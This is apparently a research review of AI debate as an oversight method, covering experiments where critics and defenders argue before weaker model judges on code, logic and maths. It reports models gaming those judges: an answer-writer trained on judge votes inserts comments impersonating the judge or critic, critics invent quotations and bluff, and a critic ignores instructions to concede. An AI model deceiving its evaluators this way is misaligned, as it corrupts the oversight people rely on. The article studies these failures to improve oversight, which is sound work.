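The correction was also easier to accept than most rebuttals. The reviewers could see the new result for themselves and blame their original scores on a technical fault, so they didn't have to admit that they had misunderstood the paper or decide whether to trust the authors. A defender who shows a rater the output of a test gives similar evidence, while arguing that the rater has misread a proof asks for more trust and effort.

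Control groups would transfer well to evaluations of model outputs. Experimenters could show some raters an answer, an unsound critique and a correct rebuttal, and compare their scores with those of raters who saw only the answer.

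## Experiments with model judges, at test time and in training

With model judges, experimenters can compare verdicts with and without a rebuttal without asking the same judge twice. One copy of the model reads the answer and the critique, and a fresh copy reads the same text plus the rebuttal, so the first verdict can't influence the second. Some researchers have done this at test time, without further training. Others have used the judge's verdicts to train the debating models, which then learn to write what the judge rewards.

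### A critic that may agree

In the test-time experiments of Elasky and colleagues, a model called the proposer answers a problem. The critic, another copy of the same model, decides whether it agrees with the answer and explains why. Both then write two more speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the answer is right. The researchers tell the critic that both sides can win if it endorses a correct answer, and that it loses if it attacks an answer the judge accepts.

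The tasks were 976 programming problems, where a program had to pass hidden tests, and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, where the model had to work out a rule from examples and produce the exact grid. The judges were much worse than the debaters at solving these problems. On the puzzles, for example, the debater Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5 percent, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5 percent.

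Earlier work gave little reason to expect a large benefit. Elasky and colleagues describe a 2024 comparison on mathematics, coding, logic and images, in which debate did only slightly better than consultancy when the judge could see all the relevant material.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) added competition mathematics. The table shows each judge's macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right answers and wrong answers.

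| Debaters and judge | Task | Answer only | Answer and unopposed defence | Answer and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Maths | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
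| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Maths | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Maths | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In the first four rows, the critique raised the score by 7 to 19 points on a 100-point scale, and the later speeches changed it by no more than 2 points. Across all eight rows, the later speeches raised the score four times and lowered it four times. The largest change was a 5-point drop for the smallest judge on mathematics.

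On mathematics, an unopposed defence lowered every judge's performance by between 7 and 11 points compared with no defence. Elasky and colleagues read the transcripts and found that it led judges to agree with wrong answers much more often. The judge did just as well with the answer alone as with a debate between the gpt-oss models, so debate's advantage over an unopposed defence (0.746 against 0.682) reflects the harm done by the unopposed defence rather than a benefit from debate.

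### Which verdicts the later speeches changed

The average could stay steady even if many verdicts changed in opposite directions. Elasky and colleagues therefore compared verdicts on the same answers with and without the later speeches. The two verdicts agreed 94 to 99 percent of the time for the three pairs on logic and code that had benefited from the critique, and 93.6 and 86.6 percent for the other two pairs.

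The published figures also show which answers gained. Suppose the later speeches lead the judge to accept r more right answers and w more wrong ones. The number of accepted answers then changes by D = r + w, and the number of errors by E = w − r. So

w = (D + E)/2 and r = (D − E)/2.

For the smaller Qwen pair, 104 verdicts changed from rejection to acceptance and 28 changed the other way, so D is 76. The judge made two fewer errors overall, so E is −2. It therefore accepted 39 more right answers and 37 more wrong ones.

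| Debaters | Changed to accept | Changed to reject | Net change for right answers | Net change for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (logic) | 0 | 1 | 0 of 75 | −1 of 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (logic) | 3 | 4 | 0 of 72 | −1 of 47 |
| Qwen3.5-122B (code) | 22 | 14 | 0 of 719 | +8 of 257 |
| gpt-oss-120B (code) | 24 | 39 | −2 of 665 | −13 of 317 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 104 | 28 | +39 of 644 | +37 of 344 |

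In the last row, acceptance rose by 6 percentage points for right answers and 11 points for wrong ones. The later speeches made the judge more willing to accept answers and may also have made it worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The 5-point difference between the increases has a margin of error of about 5 points, so it could be due to chance. Overall accuracy hardly changed because nearly two-thirds of the answers were right, so the smaller increase for right answers offset the larger one for wrong answers.

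Acceptance rose even though this judge read the critic's speech after the proposer's in each round, so the judge wasn't simply siding with the last thing it read.

The gpt-oss judge changed more usefully, accepting 13 fewer wrong answers and only two fewer right ones. The larger Qwen judge accepted eight more wrong answers and no more right ones. These changes are too small and inconsistent to support a general claim that later speeches help or harm.

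They also don't isolate the effect of a rebuttal. The full debate added speeches from both sides, so the critic could explain its objection again while the proposer answered it. The critic's extra speeches might have cancelled out any effect of the proposer's reply.

### Why the later speeches changed so little

Elasky and colleagues argue that debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. A judge that checks the critique can decide without a reply, and one that only summarises the arguments won't gain much from a reply.

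They support this by reviewing how the judges reached their correct verdicts. The judges in the three successful pairs did some checking of their own in at least 91 percent of the reviewed debates. The gpt-oss judge did so 67 to 82 percent of the time without a critic, but only 16 to 31 percent of the time with one.

The later speeches seem to have led the judges in the two unsuccessful pairs to check more. The rate of checking rose from 16 to 31 percent for gpt-oss and from 25 to 53 percent for the smaller Qwen judge. Their verdicts were hardly more accurate, so more checking was not enough. The absolute rates could be well off, because another language model, Claude Opus, classified these transcripts and no person checked its work.

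Another finding is harder to reconcile with careful checking by the judges. The larger Qwen judge's recall (the share of cases it classifies correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics tend to be wrong on harder problems, which would explain some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges were often "just rubber stamping" the critic's opinion. If so, a rebuttal should have had errors to correct.

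The reply did so little partly because the critics seldom attacked a good answer. On the logic puzzles, the Gemini critic objected to one right answer and the Opus critic to two. Three cases are too few to show whether a reply restores a judge's confidence. False objections were more common on code, ranging from 3.0 percent of all answers for gpt-oss to 10.7 percent for the smaller Qwen model. With that Qwen model, the judge rejected 113 right programs after the critique and 74 after the full debate, but the number of wrong programs it accepted rose from 110 to 147.

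A protocol that requires the critic to attack every answer would produce many more unsound critiques. A reader commenting on the post by Elasky and colleagues argued that a critic who is allowed to agree is more like the grader's assistant than an opponent. Elasky and colleagues accept that their version isn't adversarial. Their result is evidence against adding rebuttals when the critic is trying to be accurate, but much weaker evidence against adding them when the critic is trying to win.

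### What happened when a defender was right

The transcripts published by Elasky and colleagues include disputes that resemble the Python example. In one, the critic traced a correct program by hand but missed that the program reduces a counter at the end of each loop. It concluded that the program prints −1 when it should print 3. The proposer pointed out the missing step, and the critic repeated the same faulty trace. A reader could quickly settle the dispute by running the program, but not by counting assertions, because each side made two.

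In a logic puzzle, the critic claimed that one row of the proposer's grid contained a 7, a value that appears nowhere in the examples. The row contained no 7, but the critic still insisted that it did after the proposer quoted it in full. The judge already had the row and needed no special skill to check it.

The judge can also fail when the critic is right about a bug. A program for a problem called "Blocked Points" printed 4 for an input of zero, where the correct output was 1. The critic raised this case in its last speech, although it wrongly said that the program would print 0. Working through the case would have exposed the bug, but the gpt-oss judge instead wrote a table in which the program printed 1 because of a special rule for zero that the judge had invented.

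The judge's instructions may have weakened rebuttals too. The judge was told to treat the proposer's defence as potentially biased, because the proposer had a strong incentive to deny bugs. It also had to construct its own check, which sometimes went wrong. In one debate, the proposer and critic both described a correct program accurately, but the judge claimed that the program overwrote the last item in a list, even though the line just above the supposed fault prevents this.

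Elasky and colleagues also tested a simpler prompt that omitted the warning and the demand for an independent check. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge scored 0.847 both with and without the later speeches. A stronger Qwen judge scored 0.839 with them and 0.846 without. The warning therefore probably doesn't explain the null result for this pair, though the team didn't repeat the test on the logic puzzles.

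For the Claude models, Elasky and colleagues estimate that a full debate costs $1.55 per puzzle and the version that stops after the critique costs $0.76. Unless a developer expects many false objections, the money saved by skipping the later speeches may be better spent on a second independent critique or another judge's verdict.

### Selecting the best of many attempts

A critic trained to win may behave very differently from one that has only been given instructions. Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate as a training method, used best-of-n selection to study this with fewer resources than full training requires. It sampled many answers, critiques and rebuttals from existing models, then favoured the ones that did best with a judge.

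Suppose there is a pool of N answers, and r is an answer's rank by the judge's score, with N for the highest. Someone draws n answers at random, putting each back before the next draw, and keeps the best. The chance of keeping the answer with rank r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 answers and 10 draws, the highest-scoring answer has an 18 percent chance of being selected, compared with 2 percent for a single draw. More draws select more strongly for answers from the proposer that the judge scores highly. The same method can favour the critiques that lower an answer's score most and the rebuttals that raise it most.

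Arcadia Alignment mainly used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the debaters. For each question, it generated 50 answers, 50 critiques of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each critique, which took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500. A smaller Qwen model judged each exchange without reasoning first, and the score was the probability it assigned to the proposer winning.

The outcome was the share of selected answers that were correct. Selection depends on how the answers rank against one another, so a general bias towards the defender, which raises every answer's score without changing their order, can't improve this share. A rebuttal improves it only if it helps move correct answers above wrong ones.

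On programming problems from LiveCodeBench, selecting answers without a critic raised the proposer's win rate but lowered its accuracy, so the proposer was learning to fool the judge. Adding a critic reversed the fall in accuracy, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. The rebuttal also helped on ARC-AGI-1, an easier predecessor of the logic puzzles that Elasky and colleagues used. On mathematical proofs written in the Lean language, however, the rebuttal made the proposer win more often but lowered its accuracy, apparently because it helped wrong answers beat right ones.

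The Arcadia researchers also tested whether longer transcripts alone could explain the gains. They let the proposer think for as many extra words as the longest critique and rebuttal contained. Debate still did better on programming and logic, but the extra thinking did better on the proofs, so a developer with a fixed budget might do well to use it on the answer instead of on debate.

These results rest on 28 questions in the main analysis, only ten of them programming problems. The thousands of samples per question measure the effect on that question precisely, but they say little about how other questions would behave. If the benefit of a rebuttal varied between problems with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (an assumed figure), the margin of error for the average over ten problems would be

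2.26 × 20 / √10 ≈ 14 points.

The team first chose questions that Sonnet got right less than 60 percent of the time. It saw similar trends on 30 questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet sometimes got right, with a larger gain from rebuttals on the logic puzzles. This suggests that the trends don't depend only on how the first questions were chosen, but 30 questions is a small sample.

Selecting the most persuasive critiques or rebuttals made no significant difference compared with using ordinary ones written on request. The researchers warn that their method can't detect small effects, and that stronger critics might prove useful if proposers were selected more heavily.

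The debaters also could not reason privately. Critics often listed several supposed faults and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then, the judge had reason to distrust them. A critic that could think first might need less correction from a defender.

### Training with a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash using the verdicts of a weaker, fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge voted eight times on each exchange, and the rewards came from those votes. The training didn't use the problems' known answers, so the researchers could use them to check whether higher rewards came with more correct answers.

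In protocol A, with no critic, it soon stopped doing so. Alice, the answer's author, learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. These comments appeared in about 90 percent of solutions less than a third of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60 percent of the way. The judge shortened its explanations from 3,000 words to 500 and accepted more wrong answers.

With a critic (AB), the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent with the critic, 72.6 percent without one, and 77.3 percent when the developers rewarded correct answers directly, so the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between the last two. Staying accurate for longer matters more than the 2-point gain, because a developer without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

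Kenton and colleagues found no advantage from adding a rebuttal (ABA) with this judge, but they tested this only in preliminary experiments. They suggest that the judge was already doing well enough with the critique.

They then weakened the judge by not letting it reason before answering and limiting its response to under 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. With this judge, ABA did better than AB, and AB better than A, both in how well the judge kept its accuracy and in how many answers were right. Training under the weakened judge with a rebuttal reached nearly the same accuracy as training under the standard judge with only a critique.

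This is the best evidence so far that a rebuttal can help. The researchers measured the judge's performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which barely changes when a judge becomes more accepting overall, and the answers also improved. The finding also fits the Arcadia result, where the judge couldn't reason before giving its score, whereas the judges in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues could work through a problem at length.

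Still, the judge may have reached better verdicts either because it read the defence or because training with a rebuttal changed what Alice and the critic wrote beforehand. Kenton and colleagues noticed that under ABA, Alice's first answers were better and the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. The critic's behaviour stayed much the same, so the prospect of a reply doesn't seem to have made it more honest.

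The researchers could use the saved transcripts to distinguish between these explanations. They could have a fresh copy of the judge read each ABA exchange without its last turn, then compare its verdicts with the originals. The debaters' earlier turns would be identical, so any difference would come from reading the rebuttal.

### What the winners learned to write

With the weakened judge, the critic relied mostly on bluffs. It made up quotations from Alice's solution and claimed that Alice had misread the question, using bold type and capitals for emphasis. Its sound objections were nearly always about copying mistakes. In ABA, Alice answered in the same style and added accusations against the critic. Nobody would want to train a model to write the way either side did, but the exchange still helped the judge.

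Made-up quotations should be easy for a defender to refute, because the judge can check them against the original solution. That may be why the rebuttal helped here. The result may not extend to critics that have learned to make subtler false claims, because the defender would have less evidence to cite against them.

With the standard judge, a critic told to confirm correct solutions often conceded early in training. By the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic told to argue against them, because the reward for winning votes had overridden the instruction.

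The reward could also override bad instructions. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers. Alice soon learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems, apparently because that was the easier way to win. When they also told the critic to mislead the weakened judge, the critic kept inventing errors and the judge kept accepting them, but Alice's accuracy still rose about as much as usual.

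Word limits prevented the critic from winning through length alone, but it still had an incentive to exaggerate. At the highest limit, 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the contest, although Alice's accuracy remained stable. A developer might set a shorter limit for critiques than for replies, but nobody seems to have tested this.

Kenton and colleagues discuss another project, which trained debaters on easier mathematics problems and in which the critic won with spurious objections. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, mostly because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In the four-turn version (ABAB), the critic sometimes called the solution correct in its first turn, then attacked it in its last, when the author could no longer reply. The author's rebuttal turn was then useless, because it came before the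 objections. One remedy would be a rule that the critic's last turn may only answer the author's defence.

The accuracy of the solutions still rose in that project. Even if the critic attacks every answer equally harshly, a better answer may get a few more votes than a worse one, and that difference is enough to train on. The judge's verdicts would be less useful as labels, because many of the rejected solutions were correct.

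In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with known answers. It learned to classify solutions quite well, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict. They suggest that the judge may be too inconsistent or too hard to persuade. An honest defender faces the same difficulty whenever the judge has already rejected a good answer.

### Replies that may concede

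Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested a protocol that lets both models change their answers. The two models start with different answers, one of them right. In each turn, they look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and the exchange ends when they agree or run out of turns.

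On sets of expert-level questions, weaker judges were right 62.1 percent of the time with this protocol and 49.2 percent with a standard debate, in which neither side could switch. Judges chose between two answers, one of them right, so the debate result is no better than chance.

The exchange can end in three ways: both models hold the right answer, both hold the wrong one, or they still disagree. If the judge nearly always accepts an agreed answer, its accuracy is roughly

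T + Uq,

where T is the chance that the models agree on the right answer, U is the chance that they still disagree, and q is the chance that the judge picks the right side of a disagreement. Let W be the chance that they agree on the wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. In a standard debate the models never agree, so accuracy is simply q. If q is the same in both protocols, agreement helps when T + Uq is greater than q. Because T + W + U = 1, that is the same as

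T/(T + W) > q.

The protocol therefore does better when the models' agreements are right more often than the judge's own choices would be. If the judge is right 49.2 percent of the time, it would be enough for slightly more than half of the agreements to be right. If the judge is right 84 percent of the time, as people were in the best debates with human debaters, more than 84 percent of the agreements would have to be right.

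The formula also shows that the result depends mostly on the two advisers, and that the judge adds little once they agree. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers follow their instructions and reason reliably, and they acknowledge that a dishonest adviser would undermine the protocol. A rebuttal round could fail in a similar way if an honest defender conceded to an unsound critique, or if an honest critic withdrew a sound one because the defender bluffed. In either case, the rater would see a false consensus with no sign that it was false.

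It is hard to set rewards that encourage honest concessions. Suppose a defender earns 1 if the rater accepts the answer, 0 if the rater rejects it, and c for conceding. It will concede only if it thinks the probability of acceptance is below c. In the earlier worked example, a sound critique led some raters to reject a wrong answer, and 57 percent of them accepted it again after the rebuttal. A defender facing those raters would concede only if c were above 0.57. But if the same model wrote the answer, it would then earn more than half the reward for an accepted answer by admitting that its work was wrong. Rewarding the answer and the reply separately would avoid this but make the system more complicated.

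In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues allowed draws and found that debate then did no better than having no critic. They don't describe the scoring in detail, so the result may be due more to their particular rewards than to concessions in general. Elasky and colleagues have proposed a reward scheme for training in which a proposer and a critic that agree earn nothing, and both lose if they were wrong. This would give the models less reason to agree just to avoid a dispute, but the scheme still relies on someone finding out that they were wrong.

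### From model judges to human raters

The weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment is somewhat like a hurried rater who can't solve the problem and relies on what the two sides write. If the comparison holds, rebuttals should help such raters more than experts with plenty of time. But a human rater can run a program, search for a source or ask a colleague, which the judge could not do. A human rater can also get tired by the third turn, while a model processes the full text every time.

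The debaters' style is less likely to carry over to human judges. They learned bold type, capitals and accusations because these worked on one judge, and a person might find them off-putting. Training against human verdicts could produce a smoother style that is harder to notice. The lesson about incentives should hold more widely, since a critic that is rewarded for every rejection has the same reason to attack a good answer whoever is judging.

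Model judges may also share the debaters' blind spots. Elasky and colleagues took every pair in their experiments from the same family of models, and Kenton and colleagues trained one Gemini model with another as the judge. A related judge may be prone to the same mistakes as the critic, which would make false objections more persuasive to it than to a person. It might also follow a sound but technical reply more easily than a person would, which would have the opposite effect.

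Another limit is that the tasks are programs, puzzles and mathematics problems, whose answers a computer can check, so a defender can often point to decisive evidence. Even for these tasks, reliable labels are hard to get. When Elasky and colleagues reviewed 1,140 problems in a widely used programming benchmark, they found quality issues in 57 percent, including tests that reject correct programs. With such a test, a critic can truthfully predict that a good program will fail, even though the defender is right that it does what the user asked. If the defender convinced the judge, an experimenter who trusted the test would count that as a relapse.

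Part of this work could be reused directly with human raters. Elasky and colleagues released their transcripts and code, and the proposer's first speech comes after the critique and doesn't respond to anything the critic says later. An experimenter could therefore show people the answer and the critique (AB), or the same text followed by that speech (ABA). The three sets of programming debates contain about 170 critiques that reject a correct program and about 550 that reject an incorrect one, though some concern the same problem. If unsound critiques overturned 30 percent of verdicts on correct answers, as in the earlier example, two raters per correct program would produce about 100 overturned verdicts. That would be enough to detect a 20-point difference between restoration and relapse if the verdicts were independent.
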